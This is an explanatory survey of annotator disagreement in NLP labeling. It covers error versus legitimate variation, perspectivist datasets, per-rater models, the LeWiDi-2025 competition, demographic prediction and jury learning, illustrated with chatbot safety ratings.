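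One text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement paired with it says that they can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. In the second round, the same rater rejected that explanation, presumably having noticed that the text gives only a lower limit. Two of the other three raters accepted it, so a majority vote among them would have kept a mistake that the original rater caught on review.

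| Labels kept | Number | Per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their own authors still accept | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those most of the other raters accept | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

(Two raters who gave the same label to an item count once.)

Raters later judged 129 of their 878 labels (15%) to be errors. Without those, the items still have 1.5 acceptable labels on average, so error and legitimate variation are both common here. Requiring approval from the other raters gives the highest alpha, but it also discards at least 107 labels that the raters who gave them still endorsed.

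The study also tested whether unpopularity is a good sign of error. A hundred crowdworkers had labeled the same items earlier. Among the 100 labels that the fewest crowdworkers had chosen, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Among the 100 labels whose explanations received the fewest approvals from the other three raters, 47 were errors. Unpopular labels are therefore worth rechecking, but an evaluator who deleted them all would remove more considered answers than mistakes.

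The 15% error rate may not apply elsewhere, since the items came from a set chosen because people had disagreed about them. The raters were computational linguistics students and one of the researchers, so they were unusually well trained. The definition of error also relies on raters judging their own answers. A rater may abandon a good answer after reading three explanations for a different one, or stubbornly defend a bad one.

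Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed these data and found that the link between ambiguity and error depends on what counts as an error. When they counted any departure from the consensus, ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error of other items. When they used each rater's own later judgment as the standard, ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of error. Cleaning the data by consensus would therefore concentrate on items where raters were, if anything, less likely to change their minds. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the labels themselves to identify the ambiguous items.

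Whether people rejected their own explanations depended most on the individual rater. In Chew and colleagues' model, a typical rater rejects about 7% of their own explanations, while raters one standard deviation below and above reject about 2% and 21%. With only four raters this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that some people's work needs a second look much more than others'.

Chew and colleagues also propose a check for new datasets. Raters judge one another's answers, and a statistical model measures what their approval depends on. If approval depends mostly on the item, some items are hard and one gold label may be appropriate. If certain pairs of raters regularly accept each other's reasoning and reject everyone else's, the raters are probably applying different standards.

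Most datasets don't record why annotators chose their labels, so researchers have to reconstruct the reasons afterward. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* for 300 labels, three for each of 100 items. Crowdworkers had chosen the labels to describe how two neighboring passages are connected, for example by cause or contrast.

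| Researchers' classification | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Matches at least one other rater | 35% |
| Text is ambiguous | 31% |
| Subtle cues or complex sentences | 15% |
| Error | 11% |
| Design of the task | 8% |

Without the matching labels, errors make up about 17% of the disagreement and ambiguity about 48%. In one ambiguous passage, a man lowers a window and heavy rain is falling. One rater thought he lowered it despite the rain, and another thought the two events happened at the same time. Both readings are reasonable. The design problems arose because raters had to choose a connecting word, and the word for the right relation sometimes sounded awkward in the sentence.

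The 11% is the researchers' estimate. They counted a label as an error if they could not justify it themselves, and they did not ask the raters. Some raters also chose "no relation" whenever they were unsure, and the data do not distinguish those labels from considered judgments that there was no relation. Yung and colleagues conclude that on such an ambiguous task, the boundary between error and interpretation may be blurred.

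### Looking for a pattern

Without explanations or repeated ratings, an evaluator can still check whether several raters make the same unusual choices. NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues' model with a separate true label for each group, does this by comparing each rater with others in the group to estimate how often that rater answers carelessly.

Suppose the evaluator enters the three strict raters into NUTMEG as a group. Because they agree with one another on all 100 replies, NUTMEG will treat them as reliable and record "unsafe" as their group's label for the 20 contested replies. Dawid and Skene's model counted those "unsafe" ratings as false alarms. But NUTMEG would treat the three raters as equally reliable if they had all read the same faulty instructions. It can separate scattered carelessness from a shared standard, but it can't determine whether that standard is good.

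Recovering a small group's labels also takes many ratings per item. In simulations where raters answered carelessly 10% of the time, five ratings per item were enough to recover 92% of the true labels of a group that made up 30% of the raters. For a group that made up 10%, even 15 ratings per item recovered less than 92%. This is partly because, with five ratings per item, about 59% of items have no rater from the 10% group.

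Ivey and colleagues also trained models on real ratings to predict how demographic groups would judge new texts. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels produced the best predictions, and even training on majority-vote labels often did better than training on every raw rating. This supports the objection that keeping all the noise does harm. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people disagreed for reasons unrelated to their demographic group, such as whether swearing makes an encouraging remark offensive. A rater's disagreement can therefore be sincere and consistent without matching the views of any group the evaluator has recorded.

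Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, looked for patterns in the labels themselves. Three raters marked up to three emotions in each of 1,677 short passages from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The two more thorough raters put the same emotion first in 42% of passages and shared at least one emotion in 62%. When one of them chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. Two people who drew the line between related emotions in different places would produce that link, but random clicking would not.

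The remaining rater had labeled only 184 passages. If the blanks count as answers, this rater's agreement with one of the others is 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. On the 184 labeled passages alone, it is 0.39, so much of the apparent disagreement came from missing labels. But agreement between the two thorough raters also rose on those passages, from 0.38 to 0.49, so the remaining rater had apparently picked clearer ones. Reporting only the filtered figures would therefore describe an easier task than labeling the full set.

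Öhman and colleagues point out that soft labels cannot reveal these differences. If two raters choose fear and one of them also chooses anticipation, the vote shares are the same as if three ratings had split in those proportions for another reason, such as a rater leaving the item blank. The evaluator needs the individual records to tell these cases apart. The type of disagreement also matters. In a second dataset, BRIGHTER, raters disagreed about twice as much over whether fear was present as over whether anger was, but once they recognized an emotion, they disagreed about its strength to a similar degree for all emotions. A safety evaluator could likewise ask separately whether a reply carries a risk and how serious it is.

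### Clearer instructions, and who writes them

Whether raters should still disagree once the instructions are clearer depends on what the ratings are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive tasks, which record what raters themselves believe, from prescriptive tasks, in which raters apply one stated policy. A researcher who wants to know what people consider hateful needs a descriptive task, while a social media company that has to enforce its own rules needs a prescriptive one.

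An experiment tested the difference by having 60 people, randomly split into three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked to apply criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Asked to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

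Giving raters a short definition did not improve agreement. Those who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal feeling, which suggests that they relied on their own views. An evaluator who supplies one sentence of instructions and then treats dissent as a failure to follow them is probably wrong about what the raters were doing. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses had far more preparation, yet they said in interviews that they applied different clinical priorities.

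The rise to 0.78 does not show that the other groups' disagreement was confusion. Each group had different people, and those with detailed guidelines may have set their own opinions aside to apply the policy. To use instructions as a test for error, an evaluator should clarify the question without supplying the answer. "Judge the reply as if the user will follow it without seeing a doctor" specifies the situation raters should consider, whereas the earlier instruction that any reply mentioning a doctor counts as safe supplies the answer. Even specifying the situation is a choice, and it might move some of the seven lenient raters to "unsafe".

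For a prescriptive task, high agreement is the right aim. People whose posts a company removes can reasonably expect the outcome not to depend on which moderator was working that day. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in such a task as a sign that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, both worth fixing. In a descriptive task, kappa measures how much opinions vary, so requiring a minimum value makes no sense. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets for subjective tasks fall between the two, because their creators neither encouraged raters to give personal views nor told them precisely which standard to apply.

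High agreement on a prescriptive task shows that raters consistently applied a policy someone chose. Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice of policy can disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in it. They also see an advantage in writing the policy down, because outsiders can read and challenge a written policy but not a majority vote among anonymous raters. If a developer's guidelines will call two weeks an acceptable taper for any antidepressant, the three raters who object need to be heard while the developer is writing the rule. Collecting descriptive ratings first would show how many people the rule overrides and on which replies.

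## Perspectivist annotation and models of individual raters

Descriptive ratings can show whom a rule overrides only if the dataset still contains each person's answers. Perspectivist annotation requires keeping these answers separate because the differences between them may be valid. Its supporters collect several people's answers to each item and record something about who gave them.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on rater disagreement and traces the early criticism of gold labels to Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty. Aroyo later worked on DICES, and Welty on the panel-size simulations. Their approach, CrowdTruth, treats disagreement as information. It scores raters, items and labels. Later versions let these scores affect one another, so they penalize a rater less for disagreeing with others on an ambiguous sentence than on a clear one. In 2015, Aroyo and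 Welty questioned whether crowdsourced items have a single truth. Valerio Basile argued in 2020 for using raters' answers without combining them, and in 2023 he, Federico Cabitza and Andrea Campagner formalized the approach as perspectivism.

### One label or many

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) explains Cabitza and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists accept that raters differ, and may give some more weight than others, but still produce one label per item. Dawid and Skene's model fits this description. Strong perspectivists keep every view through training and evaluation, so a model has to predict the distribution of answers, or the answers of particular groups or people.

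An evaluator practices weak perspectivism by recruiting ten raters with different backgrounds to judge the 100 chatbot replies, then taking a majority vote. Under strong perspectivism, a model would lose points if it failed to predict that three raters object to the 20 contested replies.

Sirotkina recommends the weak form for factual questions, such as the status of a bill, and the strong form for evaluations, such as toxicity. The strong form can do harm on factual questions by treating mistakes as perspectives. The antidepressant reply belongs partly to each category because it raises a factual question about medicine and an evaluative one about how much risk a chatbot should take with a stranger.

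### What the dataset must record, and what that costs

A perspectivist dataset needs the individual answers, a code for each rater, each rater's relevant background and the exact instructions. Suppose the evaluator published all 1,000 ratings of the 100 replies without rater codes. Readers would see three objections to each of 20 replies, but they couldn't tell whether the same three people had objected every time, which would suggest a shared standard rather than random mistakes. Background can show what the objectors have in common, which may be medical training rather than a demographic trait. Readers need the instructions to know whether the raters were giving their own opinions or applying a policy.

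Background information can also identify raters. Two genders, four age groups, five ethnicities and five levels of education make 200 possible profiles. If all were equally common, about 60% of a 104-person panel would have a profile that nobody else on the panel shared. In practice some profiles are rarer than others, so members of small groups are the easiest to identify, and the dataset is often supposed to preserve their judgments in particular. Xu and Jurgens also warn that models built on such data can misrepresent people and reduce a group to a stereotype.

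They add that perspectivist projects need richer ratings and more computing, and make it harder to decide which ratings to filter out.

The work can also fall heavily on the people targeted by abuse. Suppose 1,000 abusive comments attack a group that includes 12 of the 240 raters in a pool. If the evaluator assigns five random raters to each comment, those 12 people read about 21 comments each. If the evaluator wants three ratings from the group on every comment, the 12 read 250 each. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, recommend having all raters label a shared set of potentially disputed items, because random assignment may give few people the items that attack their own group. This would make comparisons between groups more reliable, but every member of the group would have to read the whole set. Keeping the set small and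 letting raters skip items would limit the harm.

### A separate output for each rater

Once a dataset has rater codes, a developer can train a model to predict how each person would answer. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built one for hate speech:

1. A shared text encoder, the language model BERT, turns each post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Each rater has an output head, a small layer that turns those numbers into the probability that this rater will call the post hateful.
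3. During training, each head learns only from its own rater's answers, while the encoder learns from everyone's.

The quantity that training minimizes is

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, pⱼ(xᵢ))

where yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer to post i, pⱼ(xᵢ) is the prediction of that rater's head, and ℓ measures the error. The inner sum covers only the raters who labeled the post, so missing answers do no harm.

The data were 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled by about three of 18 people. The table compares models by F1, which balances the share of flagged posts that are hateful against the share of hateful posts that the model flags. A perfect score is 100.

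| Model | F1 against majority labels | F1 against individual answers | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Shared encoder, one output layer for all raters | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Shared encoder, one head per rater | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

A model with a separate head for each rater predicted even the majority label better than a model trained on majority labels, and took hardly any more time to train. Davani and colleagues suggest that majority votes add noise because different raters see different posts, so two similar posts can end up with opposite labels.

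The advantage was less consistent on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts that 82 people had labeled for emotions. The heads did better than the majority-trained model on only two of six emotions. After Davani and colleagues removed the 29 raters with the fewest ratings, the heads did better on four, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. Each head needs enough examples to learn from, so this method can give researchers a new reason to drop people who rated few posts, whatever their views.

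### How a final vote brings the majority back

To get one label per post, Davani and colleagues took a majority vote of the heads. Suppose a model of this kind learned to predict the ten raters of the 100 replies perfectly. A vote of its heads would still label every contested reply safe, just as a vote of the raters did, even though the model correctly predicts the strict raters' objections. Averaging probabilities gives the same result. If the strict raters' heads each give a 90% chance of "unsafe" and the others 10%, the average is 34%, still below one half.

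The vote includes the heads of raters who never saw an item, so its result can differ from the label that everyone who read the item gave. Everyone who rated a Gab post declaring that it's OK to be a Nazi called it hateful, but only eight of the 18 heads did, so the model labeled it "not hateful".

A developer can avoid this by using the heads' predictions before combining them. Davani and colleagues multiply the share of heads that predict "hateful" by the share that predict "not hateful", which gives a score from 0 when the heads all agree to 0.25 when they split evenly. This score averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. They suggest sending uncertain posts to a human moderator. In the running example, the 20 contested replies would score 0.21 and the rest 0, so a moderator would see exactly the replies in dispute. But a reply with seven objections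 would also score 0.21, so the moderator needs the heads' separate predictions too.

### A vector for each rater

A head for a yes-or-no question on top of BERT contains about 1,500 numbers, and a dataset with 5,000 raters would need more than seven million. A rater embedding replaces the head with a short list of numbers, perhaps 16, that the model learns for each person. One shared function then combines the text's numbers with the rater's:

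P(yᵢⱼ) = Softmax(φ(hᵢ, eⱼ))

Here hᵢ represents the text, eⱼ the rater, and φ the shared function. Softmax turns its output into probabilities.

In a toy version for the chatbot replies, each rater has a single number, e:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4a + ec − 2)))

Here a is 1 for a plainly dangerous reply and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 for a contested reply, meaning one that resembles the antidepressant reply, and 0 otherwise. Every rater has an 88% chance of calling a plainly dangerous reply unsafe and a 12% chance of calling a harmless one unsafe. For a contested reply, the chance is 88% for a rater with e = 4 and 12% for a rater with e = 0. The model learns to recognize contested replies from everyone's ratings, so it needs only a few ratings from a new rater to estimate e. Jury learning uses embeddings like these to predict the votes of a chosen panel.

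Developers can also group raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes clustering people by how often they agree and modeling each cluster. This predicted labels better than majority vote or a separate model for each person, and it took less computing than the separate models. The three strict raters would form a cluster of their own. A rater whose view nobody shares would have to join a cluster whose members mostly disagree with that view.

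### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

The broadest public comparison of these methods is a competition called Learning with Disagreements. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on its third edition, for which 15 teams submitted predictions. It used four datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Items | Ratings | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 31,984 | 872 |
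| MultiPICo | Whether a social media reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 94,342 | 506 |
| Par | How far two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 2,000 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or neither | 500 | 1,933 | 4 |

The released files contain every individual answer, a code for each rater, and the raters' age and gender. Some datasets include further background on the raters. The files have no field for the instructions.

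In Task A, teams predicted the distribution of answers to each item. For MultiPICo and VariErr NLI, the error is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. If 30% of raters call a reply unsafe and a model predicts 10%, it is off by 0.2 on "unsafe" and 0.2 on "safe", for a distance of 0.4. The other two datasets have ordered scales, so the organizers used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each misplaced share by how far it has to move. If 70% of raters give a severity score of 2 and 30% give a 4, a model that predicts a 2 from everyone misplaces 30% of the ratings by two points, for a distance of 0.6.

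In Task B, teams predicted each rater's answers. For MultiPICo and VariErr NLI, the score is the share of wrong predictions. For the two ordered scales, it is the average distance from the rater's actual rating, divided by the length of the scale. The organizers included a baseline that guesses at random and another that always gives the most common distribution or answer in the training data. The table shows the second baseline and the best system. Lower scores are better.

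| Dataset | Task A: baseline | Task A: best | Task B: baseline | Task B: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | 1.170 | 0.746 (Opt-ICL) | 0.239 | 0.156 (Opt-ICL) |
| MultiPICo | 0.518 | 0.422 (Opt-ICL) | 0.316 | 0.289 (Opt-ICL) |
| Par | 3.231 | 0.983 (twinhter) | 0.362 | 0.080 (twinhter) |
| VariErr NLI | 0.595 | 0.233 (twinhter) | 0.345 | 0.124 (twinhter) |

Some of the Task A leads were too small to be statistically significant. Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks, followed by DeMeVa and twinhter. Opt-ICL trained an LLM on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement and then on the competition data. To predict a rater's answer, it put as many of that rater's past answers into the prompt as possible. DeMeVa prompted GPT-4o with ten past answers, and twinhter trained a much smaller BERT model on pairs of a text and a rater.

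Two teams each entered Task A for a single dataset and tied for first on it. PromotionGo enlarged the training data for MultiPICo, partly by translating texts into other languages and back. Uncertain (Mis)Takes had an LLM write 128 explanations for each VariErr NLI item and measured how far they diverged.

All three leading teams first predicted each rater's answers, then added them up to get the distribution. This is good evidence that keeping rater codes helps even if a developer only wants to know how raters' opinions are divided.

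Individual raters' answers were much harder to predict in some datasets than in others. On MultiPICo, the irony dataset, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, and predicting the most common answer for every rater was wrong 31.6% of the time. No other team did significantly better than that baseline, which came fifth overall in Task B. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that MultiPICo has too many raters for models to learn. That can't be the whole reason, because CSC has more raters and fewer ratings from each (about 37, against 186), yet systems improved on the baseline much more there. CSC's six-point scale may give models more to learn, since people use such scales in their own ways.

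Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time. By the formula from *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, someone this inconsistent on a yes-or-no question departs from their usual answer about 15% of the time. If the irony raters were equally inconsistent, even a model that always predicted each rater's usual answer would have an error rate of about 0.15.

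The very low errors on Par and VariErr NLI also need careful interpretation. Raters explained their answers in both datasets, and the three best systems used these explanations. It is fair for a model to see a rater's reasoning for past answers, but an explanation of the answer it has to predict can reveal that answer. The organizers' overview doesn't separate these two uses.

In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs imitated one Par rater's habit of giving a 0 much more often than the others did. But the LLMs often predicted that everyone would agree on items that looked simple but divided raters. In one exchange, someone recalls when a rupee was a day's salary and another person asks, "How old are you?" More than half the raters called the question ironic. A model can therefore copy how a rater uses a scale and still fail to predict which items that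 rater will judge differently from others.

Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether any system could predict the answers of a new rater.

### Whether demographic information helps

A developer who wants to predict a new person's ratings might start from demographics. This risks the ecological fallacy, assuming that an individual behaves like the average of their group. In DICES, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the conversation about the lynching tree unsafe. Even with that gap, predicting "unsafe" for every Black rater and "safe" for every White rater would be wrong about a third of the time.

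In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics improve a model that already has a head for each rater. They used toxicity ratings from 5,002 people and added a layer for each gender, age group, level of education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups. For women, F1 was 62.23 with heads alone, 62.25 with the true gender groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group. But they tested one attribute at a time, and combinations might matter more.

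In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from five datasets, including DICES. They gave it the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with a code identifying the rater, or all of these. Demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and the code improved them much more. Adding demographics to the code made no substantial difference. For raters who were not in the training data, neither demographics nor the code helped noticeably.

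They also found that the apparent benefit of demographics came mainly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, while raters with common profiles gained little. The model seems to have used a unique profile to identify the individual rater. This also confirms the privacy concern, since four ordinary attributes were enough to single people out.

Other studies had different results. Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that adding demographics improved predictions, but adding rater codes made them worse than using the text alone. Zhang and Çöltekin obtained the strongest recent result in favor of demographics. Their model learns a representation of each rater's full profile by moving two representations closer together when the raters give a text the same label and further apart when they give it different labels. On hate speech, it reached an F1 of 0.725 (out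 of 1), compared with 0.608 for a model with one head per rater.

That comparison favors demographics more than it should. Most raters had labeled only about 20 items, which is very little for training a head, and Zhang and Çöltekin did not test rater embeddings, which work better with sparse data. The gain over text alone also depended on the encoder. A text-only model trained on majority labels scored 0.415 with the encoder in the main results but about 0.70 with two others, and with those two the demographic model scored only about 0.01 higher. The researchers also split the data by text, so nearly all the raters in the test set had been in the training set. With seven or more attributes per person, many profiles were probably unique, so the demographic model could also have used them to identify individual raters.

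Adding demographics to an LLM's prompt without further training seems even less reliable. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that including more attributes can reduce agreement with human raters. A person's own words are more useful. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts from their disclosures about themselves. Demographic details were the most useful kind of disclosure, but five of the user's past comments on similar matters worked better. In the LeWiDi competition, Opt-ICL likewise improved a lot with raters' past answers and hardly at all with demographics, although another team's smaller model benefited from nationality and ethnicity.

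Group information is more useful when the researcher wants to predict how groups will respond. Sirotkina trained a model on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 US adults to predict which groups would view an image more favorably. Someone who wants to know whether Democratic women and Republican men will rate a protest photograph differently needs to predict the difference between the groups, not any one person's answer.

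### Whose answers the models get wrong

Average accuracy can hide poor predictions for the people whom perspectivist methods are meant to include. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, checked this with 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They gave each rater a disagreement score, the average share of other raters who had answered the same item differently. They then fitted a regression:

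error = usual error + 0.025 × D + 0.001 × S + a correction for the number of test ratings

The error is the squared distance between prediction and answer, divided by the square of the scale's length. The usual error is specific to each algorithm and dataset. D is how many standard deviations a rater's disagreement score lies above the dataset's average, and S is the same measure for the share of items the rater left unanswered.

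The models were less accurate at predicting the answers of people who often disagreed with others. The 95% interval for the 0.025 runs from 0.016 to 0.033, and leaving out any one family of algorithms did not change the finding. In the example of 100 replies, strict raters disagree with an average of 15.6% of the other raters' answers, compared with 6.7% for the rest of the panel, a gap of about 2.2 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question, that gap corresponds to about five more wrong predictions per 100 for each strict rater.

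The number of items a rater had answered made no significant difference. But Lowmanstone and colleagues compared raters only with others in the same dataset, so their regression would not detect a dataset in which every rater had too few ratings for a model to learn from. Their result therefore need not conflict with the problems that separate heads showed on GoEmotions.

The study can't establish why dissenters are harder to predict. Some may have clicked at random, which also produces frequent disagreement and which no model could predict. The disagreement score also treats ratings of 4 and 5 as being as far apart as ratings of 1 and 5. Lowmanstone and colleagues left out prompted LLMs because they cost too much and predicted no better in early tests, so the result may not apply to systems like Opt-ICL. But DeMeVa's models wrongly predicted unanimity, which suggests that LLMs have a similar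 weakness.

Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that models need more work for people with unpopular opinions. They also advise dataset builders who want high model performance to focus on guidelines that increase agreement. That advice makes sense if raters disagreed because they misunderstood the task. If they understood it, following the advice would improve the score by removing the answers that are hard to predict. Builders would have less reason to remove those answers if errors were reported separately for raters who often dissent.

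## Jury learning

Even with a model that predicts each rater's answer, someone must choose whose answers should decide the verdict. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues proposed that developers make this choice openly. A developer describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The system predicts how raters who fit that description would judge a comment and combines their predicted answers into a verdict.

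### From a comment to a verdict

The system takes three inputs: the text, a code for the rater, and the groups the rater reported belonging to, such as race, gender and political affiliation. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A recommender model, the kind used to predict which films a viewer will like, combines this with embeddings for the rater and the rater's groups. The group embeddings draw on every member's ratings, which helps when a person has rated only 20 comments. The rater's own embedding captures how that person differs from their groups.

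The recommender is a Deep & Cross Network. Its cross layers multiply the inputs together, so it can learn that a certain rater is strict only about comments on religion. Each cross layer computes

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wxₗ + b) + xₗ

where x₀ holds the text, rater and group numbers, xₗ is the previous layer's output, W and b are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An ordinary neural network picks up whatever patterns these products miss.

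A film recommender can use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated the new comment, so the prediction has to come from how the rater judged similar texts. Gordon and colleagues trained the language model and the recommender together for two passes through the data. They then froze the language model, which overfits quickly, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

To judge a comment with the trained system:

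1. The developer describes the seats, usually twelve. A seat can require one trait, several traits, or a particular person from the dataset.
2. The system draws a matching rater at random for each seat and predicts that rater's score.
3. It averages the scores, or takes a majority vote if the answers are yes or no.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 100 juries and returns the median result.

Taking the median of the juries' means limits the effect of large errors in the model's predictions for a few jurors, but it doesn't help if the model is wrong about most of them in the same direction. The interface also shows how often the juries reached a different verdict. Developers can vary the jury's makeup by topic, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women's rights.

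### One reply before two juries

Suppose raters score the antidepressant reply for harm from 0 to 4, and it counts as unsafe if the mean score is 1 or more. The toxicity study used the same scale and cut-off. The dataset records which raters have medical training. The model predicts scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often for those raters, and scores of 0 and 1 equally often for everyone else.

| | Jury A | Jury B |
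|---|---|---|
| Seats for raters with medical training | 2 | 6 |
| Seats for other raters | 10 | 6 |
| Median of the juries' mean scores | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Share of juries with a mean of 1 or more | about 10% | about 93% |
| Verdict | Safe | Unsafe |

Every rater's predicted score is the same in both columns. A pharmacist who would give the reply a 3 on jury B would also give it a 3 on jury A, but jury A has fewer seats for pharmacists.

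In this example the median equals the groups' average scores weighted by their seats: (2 × 2 + 10 × 0.5) / 12 = 0.75. A developer could therefore get the same verdict by reweighting group averages, without drawing any juries. Drawing juries also measures how much the verdict depends on which individuals are drawn.

The system can also search for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict. If group k has pₖ seats and a predicted score of sₖ, the search looks for new whole numbers of seats, pₖ*, that

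minimize Σ (pₖ − pₖ*)², subject to Σ pₖ* = 12 and Σ pₖ*sₖ / 12 > 1

For jury A, four medical seats give a mean of exactly 1, which is still safe under this formula. The verdict changes with five medical seats and seven others, which give a mean of 1.125, so three seats have to change. Squaring the differences favors spreading a change over many groups. Moving two seats from one group to another gives a total of 8 (2² + 2²), while taking one seat from each of two groups and adding one to each of two others gives a total of 4.

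### The 2022 evaluation

Gordon and colleagues used the 107,620 toxicity comments that also appear in the panel-size simulations and held back 5,000 for testing. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual scores. The standard classifier is BERTweet trained on combined labels, so it makes the same prediction for every rater.

| Raters | Number in the test set | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
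|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,262 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

A version given the raters' groups but not their codes had an error of 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from identifying individual raters, which fits the later evidence that rater codes help more than demographics.

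To test whole juries, Gordon and colleagues took 550 comments with ten ratings each and treated each comment's ten raters as a jury. Jury learning's prediction of the mean rating was off by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. But jury learning was given the identities of the ten raters, so the result is good evidence that a small panel's label depends on its members, and weaker evidence that jury learning is better at estimating what people in general think. If the errors for the ten raters had been independent, averaging would have reduced the individual-rater error of 0.61 to about 0.2, so the model probably makes some of the same mistakes about many jurors.

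Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all of them active on Discord, to design juries of twelve for a hypothetical platform. They analyzed 16 of the juries, excluding two whose designers had used "Other" to mean "anyone". The implicit jury behind the standard classifier was 74% White. About 75% of the jurors in the moderators' juries were non-White, 2.9 times the share in the implicit jury, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. For the people who could fill these seats, jury learning had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

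On average, the moderators' juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

The 13.6% can't all be attributed to the moderators' choices, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. A cleaner test would run the dataset's own mix of raters through jury learning and count how many verdicts change when the moderators' juries replace that mix. The error figures are also from 2022 and all come from models built on BERTweet, so they don't show how much the method would add to a current language model.

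The paper calls this a field evaluation, but no platform acted on the verdicts. Nobody asked the people who wrote the comments, or the people the comments attacked, whether they preferred the new outcomes. In a survey in the supplement, moderators and ordinary users rated how legitimate each method was, but only from a description of it. In an article by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Gordon says that "it really matters who you ask" what a community should allow. The article adds that a moderator who consults the wrong people may let through content that drives some members away. The study did not measure whether members stay. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), an analysis of how studies handle imperfect labels, notes that Gordon and colleagues also did not examine how unobserved information might affect raters' views of toxicity.

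### Predicted jurors are not people

Unlike real jurors, predicted jurors don't question each other, give reasons or change their minds. The person whose judgment is predicted may never learn that the prediction helped decide a case. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that they left out deliberation and that no model imitates its raters perfectly. They recommend that people from the affected groups audit the predictions.

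Jury learning and the usual alternative, a standard classifier, both rely on predictions. The classifier applies a majority's past answers to comments those people never saw, and it makes larger errors about individuals. A platform with millions of comments can't have twelve people review each one, but it can save human panels for selected cases. *Venire* (2024), a review system for community moderators, uses machine learning to guide that kind of panel review.

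The evaluation doesn't show that the model predicts broad groups worse when they have fewer raters, since Hispanic raters were the fewest in the table and had the lowest error. But the dataset had too few people matching some narrower combinations of characteristics, so Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that frequent dissenters are harder to predict, which is also a concern because developers may choose a jury precisely to hear from them.

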